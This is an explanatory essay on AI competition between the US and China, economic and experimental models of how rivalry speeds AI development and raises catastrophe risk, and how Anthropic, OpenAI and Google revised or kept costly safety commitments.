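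Rendall and colleagues observe that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and they compare it to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. They accept that some of the people involved probably believe what they say, so the evidence about China's aims has to settle the question.

Anthropic sees much more ambition in China than Ó hÉigeartaigh does. Its paper says that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and that the Chinese military uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Executives at leading Chinese developers complain that a lack of chips holds them back. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter limits on their access to chips, so it has an interest in this account being believed. Even if all of it is correct, it shows that China wants to be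 powerful in AI, not that it is trying to reach AGI first. One of the main Chinese policies Anthropic describes, AI+, aims to spread AI through the economy.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cite indirect evidence against a race. In a real race, they would expect governments to invest heavily in the most advanced systems, researchers to stop moving between rival countries, and companies to stop publishing models for anyone to download. Part of this evidence has weakened since 2025. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Chinese developers seemed to be keeping their best models to themselves, though they may just want to make money from them. Still, Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They add that America has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its limits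 on chip sales to China.

The public evidence therefore suggests that China is competing hard but not making an all-out push for AGI. A secret programme is still possible, although the huge data centres it would need are fairly easy to spot. China could also become dangerous without racing, because a country that copied the leader's advances a few months later would still acquire most of the power that worries Amodei.

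The Chinese reaction to Amodei's September essay shows how race talk can spread. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as a technology that settles national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". His remarks appeared in the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, so they may reflect the official line more than what Chinese developers plan to do.

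### Keeping the lead while slowing down

Amodei and others who want America to lead think it can do so without racing at full speed, by slowing China instead. Their main tool is export controls, which in this case are government limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking machines abroad. Chhabra called access to this technology "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

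The American developers in the earlier example are six months ahead and working at half speed. If their Chinese rivals work at full speed, the lead lasts a year and safety researchers gain six months. If chip shortages hold the Chinese developers to 70% of full speed, the lead lasts two and a half years and the researchers gain fifteen months. Unlike a faster American programme, export controls also widen the lead without bringing dangerous American systems any closer.

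Parrack thinks the United States can afford to slow down because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. The American developer could therefore hold back part of its capacity and still keep up.

The computing power not spent on research would be useful too. Suppose China has one unit of computing power and the United States has nine, and China spends half a unit on research. If the United States matches that, it has 8.5 units left to run AI in its economy and armed forces, while China has half a unit, a ratio of 17 to 1. Parrack adds that OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release because it moved carelessly fast, so a steadier pace might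 not be slower in the end.

These figures depend on the controls working. Anthropic is optimistic that they will, citing an estimate that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But it also describes smugglers and foreign data centres that get around the rules. A large advantage in chips also doesn't protect a model from theft, which is why Parrack wants American companies to use a slower pace to improve their security.

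Anthropic also rejects the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. It expects a continuing contest. This answers critics who ask what the finish line is, but it weakens the case for a duty to win because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, losing is much less frightening if the loser can catch up later.

This route makes China's cooperation harder to get. Anthropic believes that safety talks will go best when America has a large lead, and Amodei wants to negotiate with China while keeping the controls. The technology commentator Xiang Ligang, whom Stan quotes, called this hostile because Amodei says he will eventually need China's help but also wants to hold the country back. The two aims can coexist to some extent, since the White House took steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But under an agreement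 to slow down on Amodei's terms, Beijing would have to accept staying in second place, which is a far larger concession than setting up a hotline.

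## How much speed and risk does competition add?

People who disagree about duty and competition mostly agree that rivalry makes AI development faster and less safe. This is hard to test, because nobody can observe a world in which one company develops AI alone. Economists have therefore built models of the race, and two researchers paid volunteers to play a simplified version of it. For any given level of danger, a model can show how much of the speed comes from rivalry and what would reduce it, but it can't measure how dangerous AI is.

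Armstrong and colleagues' early model left out how companies share the industry's resources, and its teams couldn't react to one another over time. Models published between December 2025 and November 2026 fill some of these gaps.

### More companies and less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance of a catastrophe but delays AGI. The key assumptions are that being first is enormously valuable and that a catastrophe hurts every company, whoever causes it.

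If the industry's total resources stay the same but more companies share them, more of the total goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. One reason is that a company's safety work matters most if it wins, and each new rival makes winning less likely.

Once the number of companies passes a critical point, they race to build AGI even though the winner can expect a net loss. Suppose AGI is worth $100 billion to the winner if it works, but has a 60% chance of causing a disaster that costs every company $100 billion. The winner can expect to lose $20 billion, since its expected profit is $40 billion and its expected damage is $60 billion. A company that loses the race has the same expected damage but no profit, so it can expect to lose $60 billion. Each company would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, it would rather be the winner.

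Dziuda gives much the same explanation in a summary by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026). Staying out of the race wouldn't protect a company from a catastrophe, so the company might as well join and try to win. This is a purely selfish version of the replaceability argument.

The critical number also determines how extra money or computing power affects safety. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. They can also make it safer if there are few companies, because the companies spend some of the resources on safety, but they make it more dangerous in a crowded field. Limiting access to chips could therefore reduce safety if only a few developers are competing. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, which would benefit today's leading developers. Nobody knows the critical number for the real industry, so it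 isn't clear which case applies.

### Why a larger disaster may not deter anyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026; first circulated in December 2025) disputes the common assumption that a sufficiently terrible risk would make rivals hold back. In Tan's model, two countries can each deploy AGI, and the game ends when one does. The country that deploys first pays for the project and, if the AI is safe, wins the whole prize. If the AI is unsafe, both countries suffer the same disaster.

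Suppose the project costs $10 billion, the prize is worth $100 billion and the AI has an 80% chance of being safe.

| Expected result, $ billion | Disaster costs each country $1 trillion | Disaster costs each country $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −130 | −1,930 |
| Let the rival deploy | −200 | −2,000 |
| Advantage of deploying first | 70 | 70 |

The disaster is equally likely whichever country deploys, so its cost is the same in both rows and cancels out when a country compares them. Even if the disaster were ten times worse, the advantage of going first would still be $70 billion.

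In this example, a country gains by deploying before its rival if the prize exceeds $12.5 billion. But deploying is worthwhile in itself only if the prize exceeds $262.5 billion, or $512.5 billion if the country also counts its rival's losses. Tan calls the range between $12.5 billion and $262.5 billion the "suicide region", because both countries rush to deploy even though each expects to lose by it. With a $10 trillion disaster, this region extends to about $2.5 trillion.

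The result is even worse if each country thinks it is more careful than the other. Suppose a country thinks its own AI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%. In that case, letting the rival deploy costs $300 billion, and the advantage of going first rises from $70 billion to $170 billion. With the larger disaster, the advantage is more than $1 trillion. The people who most fear AI and most trust themselves then have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan gives Altman, Amodei and Musk as examples of leaders who justify speed this way.

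Tan proposes two ways to change the incentives. A regulator could require developers to deposit money, which they would lose if they deployed AI without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster to close the gap completely. Tan admits nobody could pay that much, but a smaller deposit would still help. Or the competitors could agree in advance that the winner will share the prize. In the example with a $1 trillion disaster, the loser would need to receive about 49% of the prize. That is a lot to ask, but a country has little reason to rush if coming second pays almost as well as winning.

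### When high risk can stop a race

Other researchers have found that the danger can restrain rivals. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon's 2025 model for RAND, as Tan describes it, cooperation becomes stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their players choose before the race begins, while his are already racing and expect the other side to speed up.

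*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two rival companies that keep adjusting to each other, each choosing a speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate slower than full speed. There is no danger as long as the most capable AI stays within what researchers know how to make safe. While it is beyond that threshold, a disaster could happen at any moment and permanently end both companies' profits.

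Suppose moving at full speed adds 12% a year to a company's profits, while a rival at full speed takes away 6%. Suppose also that safety advances at half of full speed, and that the chance of disaster is constant once AI has passed the threshold.

| Yearly chance of disaster beyond the threshold | Stable outcomes for two companies level with each other and with safety |
|---|---|
| Below 3% | Both race |
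| 3% to 6% | Both race or both keep to the safe pace, depending on what each expects |
| Above 6% | Both keep to the safe pace |

The lower limit comes from comparing two companies that race with two that don't. If both race, their profits grow by 6% a year, compared with 3% if both keep to the safe pace. Racing together is therefore worth it only if the yearly chance of disaster is below 3%.

The upper limit comes from the case of a company slightly ahead of a rival that never slows down. If the leader drops to the safe pace, it gives up 6% a year in growth but avoids the danger until the rival catches up. When the danger is above 6% a year, the leader benefits from a short slowdown even though the rival keeps racing, so racing at all times can't be a stable outcome.

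Fudenberg and Koh reach a different conclusion from Tan mainly because they make different assumptions about what happens when one side waits. In Tan's comparison, a country that waits lets its rival deploy immediately, with the same chance of disaster, so waiting does not reduce the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger comes from whichever AI is most advanced, so a leader that slows down reduces that danger for a while. Safety research also progresses in the meantime, and the rival may slow down too.

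Suppose we change Tan's example so that if one country waits, its rival deploys later, when the AI is 88% likely to be safe instead of 80%. Waiting then costs $120 billion, compared with $130 billion for deploying first. With a $10 trillion disaster, waiting is better by $730 billion. The size of the disaster again deters the country from deploying first, because waiting now makes a disaster less likely.

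The papers also differ in that Tan increases the size of the disaster, while Fudenberg and Koh increase its probability. Even in Tan's model, a more likely disaster discourages deployment a little, because a country collects the prize only if its AI is safe. If the chance of safety fell from 80% to 40%, the prize needed to justify going first would double to $25 billion.

Tan's assumption fits the last days of a race between equals, when any delay lets the rival launch, while Fudenberg and Koh's fits a leader far enough ahead to slow down for a while. But their result is less reassuring if AI is already far ahead of safety research. Waiting for safety to catch up then means a long period of danger and lost growth, so the companies may race despite the high risk.

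Tan also predicts that smaller disasters, often called warning shots, won't slow the race because they leave the prize intact. Leaders of several developers called for a slowdown after the break-ins of summer 2026, which is slight evidence against this prediction. It would be much stronger evidence if they had had to give anything up to make those calls.

### Trust and monitoring

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and examines why agreement is so hard.

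In this model, two companies advance at the same speed until they stop, and a company that stops cannot restart. When the danger is low, each company continues regardless of what its rival does. When the danger is high, each wants to stop only if the other stops too, so this is an assurance game like the one in the hospital example. If each company sees immediately when the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point, because the first to stop knows that its rival will follow.

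That reasoning fails if news travels slowly. A company that stops would let its rival pull ahead for months, so both may race until disaster strikes. The reasoning can also fail if each company suspects that the other is reckless and would never stop. The companies always race until disaster when trust is low, may either stop at once or race to the end when it is moderate, and almost always stop when it is high.

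Better monitoring usually helps, but a small improvement can make things worse. If a company can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped, it may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first, and when both companies think this way, neither stops early. Even faster monitoring solves the problem, because a company that stops can then count on its rival to respond almost immediately.

Secrecy causes similar trouble in Fudenberg and Koh's model with adjustable speeds. Developers often have more capable AI than they have released, so a company could speed up and build a lead before its rival noticed. In the example above, suppose the yearly danger is 4% and companies discount future profits by 8% a year. The safe pace can then hold as long as each company learns what the other has built within about seven years. But the example's growth rates are very low for AI, and if everything happened ten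 times as fast, the limit would be about nine months.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators as a remedy. These are outside assessors who work inside a company with employee-like access, and they could report on AI before its release. But no amount of monitoring will make companies hold back if the danger is too low to make restraint profitable.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much speed rivalry adds. In its model, three developers go through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all three.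 One developer wins a commercial prize, and finishing earlier improves a developer's chances of winning it.

In the main scenario, the racing developers are assumed to finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint profits, they would take 69 months with a 6% chance.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff at full speed | 18 months | A scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group |
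| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | The same scenario |
| Chance after a 12-month pause | 40% | The scenario's figure for strict regulation, which Gan applies to a pause |
| Computing power spent on capability research | 50% | Assumed for racing developers |
| Prize as a share of the industry's final value | 50% | Assumed |
| Discount rate | 0.25% a month | Assumed |
| Effect of a year's head start on a developer's odds against a rival | 2.5 times better | Fitted so that racing developers choose 50% |

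Gan takes an 18-month takeoff as given and works out what would make profit-seeking companies choose that speed. He therefore doesn't show that rivalry makes takeoff last 18 months.

If all three developers, starting from full speed, delayed by one month, they would learn more about safety before reaching each new level of capability, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%. Gan measures this as a fall of about 8.3 points in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly danger added up over the whole period. The only downside for the developers is that their profits would arrive a month later, which Gan treats as equivalent to 0.25 points of hazard. They would therefore keep adding months of delay until another month reduced the hazard by only 0.25 points, which happens when takeoff lasts 69 months.

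Delay is much less worthwhile for a developer that acts alone. It removes only its own third of the hazard, or about 2.75 points, and loses the same amount: 0.25 points because its profits arrive later and 2.5 points because a rival becomes more likely to win the prize. The developer therefore stays at full speed, ignoring the protection its delay would also have given the other two.

The common rule would nearly halt capability research, since developers would spend just 0.06% of their computing power on it. They would still finish because computing power doubles every six months, giving each developer nearly 3,000 times its starting amount after 69 months. A rule that allowed at most 12 months of delay would make takeoff last 30 months and leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

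Gan then separates the effect of the contest for the prize from that of the hazard each developer ignores.

| | Share spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race with both effects | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Ignored hazard only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule, with neither effect | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

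The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest accounts for 63 of those points, or 91%, if it happens first, but only 39% if developers first start counting all the hazard they add. The average across the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two effects multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times as much weight to every private reward for speed, including the prize.

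The contest's large share partly reflects how Gan set up the calculation. He adjusted the contest until it was strong enough to explain a research share of 50%. If real developers move fast because their leaders underestimate the danger, or because they have borrowed heavily, this method would wrongly attribute their speed to the contest.

The assumed level of danger matters even more. If the chance of catastrophe were 25% instead of 75%, the common rule would cut the risk to about 4%, and the contest's average share of the reduction would fall to 44%. Below about 12%, impatience and ignored hazard would lead three developers to use more than half their computing power for research even without a prize. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. Someone who accepts those figures can still think developers move too fast, but has much less reason to blame the contest.

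In Gan's model, adding developers also speeds up takeoff and makes catastrophe more likely. With two developers instead of three, takeoff takes about 28 months and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With four, it takes less than 15 months and the chance is 81%. This agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, although Gan gives each new developer its own computing power instead of dividing a fixed total.

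Gan applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed. If every developer raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, racing developers would put the remaining 75% into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. This split is unrealistic because it leaves no computing power to serve customers. The model leaves out customer revenue during takeoff, which real developers need to pay their bills.

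### Why companies might want rules that bind them all

If only one of Gan's three developers adopts the common rule's pace, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction that a rule for all three would bring. The developer that adopts the slower pace also lowers its own payoff. Gan doesn't report payoffs, but they can be calculated from his formula and figures.

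| | Expected payoff, with the race set at 100 |
|---|---|
| All three race | 100 each |
| One slows down alone | 79 for that developer, 212 for each rival |
| A common rule slows all three | About 330 each |

A developer that slows down alone loses about a fifth of its expected payoff, because its chance of winning the prize falls from one third to about 1%. Its rivals' expected payoffs more than double, since they face less danger and have one fewer competitor. A rule that slows everyone down more than triples each developer's expected payoff, mainly because the companies are far more likely to survive.

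A selfish company can therefore race as hard as it can and sincerely ask for a law to stop the race. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita says that companies may also have selfish reasons to back such rules, because shared limits let them keep up with rivals without cutting safety. Calling for a limit while ignoring it doesn't prove hypocrisy, since these models predict that a company would do both.

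How much a company gains from a common rule depends on how dangerous it thinks AI is. With a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule raises each developer's payoff by only about 19%. A company that expects to win the race, or that sees little danger, might easily prefer no rule. A rule can also protect established companies from newcomers, so a company's public call for regulation reveals little about its reasons, and its lobbying on particular clauses is better evidence.

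A voluntary promise to keep to the common pace would fail in Gan's model, because each developer would gain by speeding up again. The Harris School of Public Policy describes a more hopeful model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which a company that credibly commits to more safety work can lead its competitors to slow down too, and this can leave all of them better off. Gan finds that rivals' response depends on the prize. In his main scenario, they don't react to a very small slowdown, and they speed up if the prize is small compared with what each company would keep anyway.

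Gan finds that developers would also reach the common pace if they all published their capability findings immediately. No developer could then get ahead, so there would be no race. Each developer's research would advance all three developers' AI together, so each would weigh the full risk against the full benefit, as someone setting a common rule would. Sharing findings differs from only knowing how far along a rival is, which increased the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

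Real companies are unlikely to publish so completely. A delay of even a few months would bring back some of the competition, and any secret research would bring back more. Published findings would also reach foreign developers and criminals, who are not included in the model. Publication may therefore work better within a small group of developers who already trust one another than across the world.

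### An experiment with paid volunteers

All these models assume that companies calculate carefully. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people behave by pairing online volunteers as rival companies. In each round, both players chose a safe or an unsafe move. A safe move advanced a player one step, while an unsafe move advanced them one and a half steps and earned more points immediately.

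Each game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. But a player who won or tied could lose everything, and the chance of this rose with the share of their moves that were unsafe. For a player who had made only unsafe moves, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

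Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected fewer unsafe moves in the 90% group than in the 60% group, and they expected players' general taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe moves. But the two groups behaved almost identically, and taste for risk didn't predict unsafe moves in the main regressions, which covered 338 participants and 2,888 decisions.

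The level of risk may have mattered so little because the rules gave players in every group a good reason to take at least one risk. In a nine-round game against someone who always plays safe, a single unsafe move is enough to win. Even in the 90% group, that move has only a 10% chance of losing everything, so it yields an average of about 99 points, compared with 59 for playing safe and tying.

The researchers added the 10% group after the first results surprised them. Its players behaved differently from those in the other groups, but the paper is inconsistent about how. One caption reports more unsafe moves at the higher risk levels, while the regression results and the discussion suggest fewer.

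In an exploratory analysis, where they looked for patterns after seeing the data, the researchers found that players were more likely to make an unsafe move if their rival had just made one. In the main regressions, the odds were roughly twice as high. But in another analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others, the effect was much smaller and just missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

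The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, those who were behind were more likely to turn unsafe, but this result was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for each player's first move. After a player's own unsafe move, the pattern disappeared or reversed. The researchers warn against reading their results as cause and effect.

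A game like this can show that people respond to a rival's conduct even when the rules and stated risks stay the same. That makes it more plausible that executives would match a competitor's shortcuts, and it fits the idea that many people will be careful if others are. The game can't show how often companies match each other's shortcuts, because a volunteer playing for a few points has no board, customers, regulators or safety staff, and doesn't have to live with the result.

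The experiment also can't show that competition itself makes people less safe, because every participant had a rival and the same prize. To test that, the researchers would need to compare them with people who developed the technology alone, or vary the size of the prize. In this game, an unsafe player also risked only their own winnings. If one player's unsafe moves could wipe out both players' winnings, the experiment would test whether people hold back to avoid a shared disaster, which Tan disputes with Fudenberg and Koh.

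## Do companies keep safety promises that cost them something?

In Gan's model, a developer that slows down alone loses about a fifth of its expected payoff. If real companies face similar losses, we would expect them to keep safety promises that barely hurt their business and drop those that hurt it badly, however sincerely they made them. Companies have now published enough promises to test this. For each one, it helps to ask what the company promised, what pressure it came under, what it did, and what it lost, or would have lost, by keeping the promise.

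Clear breaches of safety promises are hard to find in the best-known cases. Companies more often rewrite a promise before it requires them to do something painful. As a result, much of the evidence consists of two versions of the same document.

### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic's safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (adopted in May 2025), set one threshold at the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. A model that reached this threshold needed filters that could withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and enough security to stop criminal hackers from stealing it. Anthropic said that if it couldn't provide these "level three" safeguards or an equivalent stopgap, it would withdraw or delete the model, and pause the training of any equally capable model until the security was ready.

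Anthropic kept this promise when it first came due. It switched on the level-three safeguards that same month, although it couldn't determine from its tests whether its model had crossed the threshold. It had expected the security standard to require 5–10% of its employees to work on security and related tasks. When it announced its next major revision, Anthropic (2026) called the burden on its operations reasonable.

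Anthropic had also narrowed the promise beforehand. The May 2025 version no longer required level-three security to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have or can request access to the systems that run the model. Anthropic reasoned that amateur weapon-makers were more likely to trick a released model than to steal one. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company had promised in its 2023 policy to define level four before releasing a level-three model, but released one without publicly doing so. A spokesperson called that policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision.

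The biggest change came on 24 February 2026, with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

| | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | Of the safeguards it recommends to the industry: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| If safeguards aren't ready | "we will pause training" of models that need level-three security | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
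| If a rival is careless | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | Anthropic may go ahead, with extra approval if comparison with rivals is a major reason |
| Protection from state hackers | Required for AI that dramatically speeds up AI development | Recommended to the whole industry |
| Reporting | Summaries when it releases a model | A risk report every three to six months, covering some unreleased models |

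Anthropic's main reason is the collective action problem, since the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would no longer be able to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

The announcement gives three further reasons:

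- The thresholds turned out to be blurry. Anthropic's models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models exist before they finish.
- Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, so Anthropic could no longer expect a crossed threshold to prompt new rules.
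- One company may be unable to build the highest safeguards at all. Anthropic cites a RAND report in which protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have technically kept the old promise by defining the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them. It says it rejected this because it would have undermined the policy's purpose. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, describes another problem with the old rules. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger a very expensive pause, so the company had an incentive not to do so.

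A developer with no rivals would also face inconclusive tests and security standards it couldn't meet, but it could wait until the tests and its security improved. Competition therefore explains why Anthropic gave up its promise to wait, while a change of judgement better explains why it stopped specifying detailed safeguards for models that don't exist yet.

### When Anthropic would still delay

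Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay concern "highly capable" models, which for now means AI that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will match their precautions, and delay if it has to. Neither promise covers the case where a careless rival is close behind, which is when the pressure to hurry is greatest.

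Suppose there is a 20% chance that Anthropic is clearly ahead, and that otherwise three rivals are level with it, each with a 70% chance of having strong safeguards. In that second case, all three rivals would have strong safeguards about a third of the time, so one of the two promises would apply in roughly 47% of cases overall. If Anthropic could get convincing evidence only half the time, that would fall to 24%.

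Conditional promises still have some merit. In the prisoner's dilemma version of the hospital case, an unconditional promise to wait would let a greedy rival launch first and take the business. If the company instead promises to match the rival's precautions, the rival has some reason to be careful. But this works only if companies can show one another how careful they are, and if one of them is willing to take precautions first.

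The old promise was also less firm than it sounded. In a footnote on page 13 of the May 2025 policy, where readers could easily miss it, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund found that the 2023 version allowed this only in an "extreme emergency" and that the second version broadened the exception. They say many people still took the pause commitment as binding, and that Anthropic failed to correct them. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* goes further and argues that the policy clearly read as unconditional. The commenter recalls Anthropic employees saying they would revise the policy as they learned more, but never that it depended on what rivals did.

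Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also value the new risk reports, though Anthropic still largely assesses its own work. They think it could have committed unconditionally to more, such as minimum spending on its safety goals.

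They also worried that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The Future of Life Institute found weaker pause promises at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which is consistent with that worry but doesn't show that those companies were following Anthropic. After the rewrite that was supposed to make its promises more realistic, Anthropic kept revising its policy. The change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July.

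### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to give up far more. It said it feared that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", so if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". This would typically apply if the project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

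OpenAI could lose most of its business by keeping this promise. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* nevertheless presents it as a real restraint and part of a structure that "aligns our incentives with a good outcome". The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that followed OpenAI's 2025 conversion into a more conventional company, lists the promise among those that survived.

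*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published the following April, doesn't include the promise. The closest it comes is saying that OpenAI expects it will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer rival. That may be right, but the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so the company hasn't clearly withdrawn the promise. Altman commits to being transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he doesn't explain the omission.

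A change of judgement could explain it. Altman now argues that the great danger is a small group controlling superintelligence, and wrote on his blog that the answer is "for no one to have the ring". Someone who believes this might not want to help any single project finish first. But this view also suits a company that intends to keep competing, and Altman hasn't said which reason mattered.

The original promise was also easy to avoid, because OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival shared its values and was ahead. Its nonprofit foundation controls the company, but *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, reports that nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. To keep the promise, those nine would have to give up a business they also have a duty to run.

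OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). This matters less than the missing clause, because a mission statement doesn't commit a company to anything specific.

### OpenAI's rule for careless competitors

OpenAI's safety framework is more precise about rivals. It rates a model's capability as "High" if the model could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. High models need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before they are released, and Critical models also need them during development.

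In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its *Preparedness Framework* that lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the danger to everyone and limit how much its own precautions could help. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to rigorously confirm what the rival has done, publicly acknowledge that it is relaxing its requirements, judge that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

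These conditions are stricter than they may look, but how well they work depends on the kind of danger. Criminals can switch to the least protected model, so after a rival's careless release, OpenAI could relax its own filters a good deal without adding much risk. But when a model can cause harm by itself, a second badly controlled model adds a second source of danger. The exception is therefore fairly reasonable for misuse, but it should almost never apply to loss of control.

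The promise to remain "more protective" requires little if the rival has almost no safeguards. If the rival blocks 20% of dangerous requests and OpenAI blocks 95%, OpenAI could drop to 30% and still be more protective. Only the condition about overall risk would stop it, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. Competition plainly explains this revision, since the exception applies only when a rival has been careless.

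### Google's pledge on weapons

Google kept an expensive promise for several years before dropping it. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. That October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles, though it also lacked some of the certifications it needed.

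In February 2025 Google removed the list of things it would not do. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, which leaves room for some military work. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained in a blog post that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing for leadership in a more complicated world, and that "democracies should lead in AI development". They argued that companies and governments that shared democratic values should therefore work together on AI that protects people and supports national security.

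This is a version of the view that winning the race is a duty, and Google's leaders may sincerely have come to hold it. Google also had a competitive reason to change its policy, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both started defence work by the end of 2024. If Google had only wanted to help democracies defend themselves, it could have made a narrower change, such as allowing defensive systems while keeping the ban on autonomous weapons. It removed the whole list, which suggests that it also wanted more freedom to choose what it worked on.

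### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In the same week that Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, it was under pressure to drop its limits on military use of Claude. It had won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic agreed to most military uses, but refused the department's later demand to allow any lawful use. Dario Amodei argued that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values, and that today's AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. Officials replied that the law, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses its tools.

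President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the label while it considered a related case.

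The contract itself was worth little more than Anthropic's daily revenue by the third quarter. Losing all federal customers and some contractors would cost far more, though public sympathy may have offset part of the loss. Anthropic knew about the threats before it refused, so the refusal is strong evidence of sincerity.

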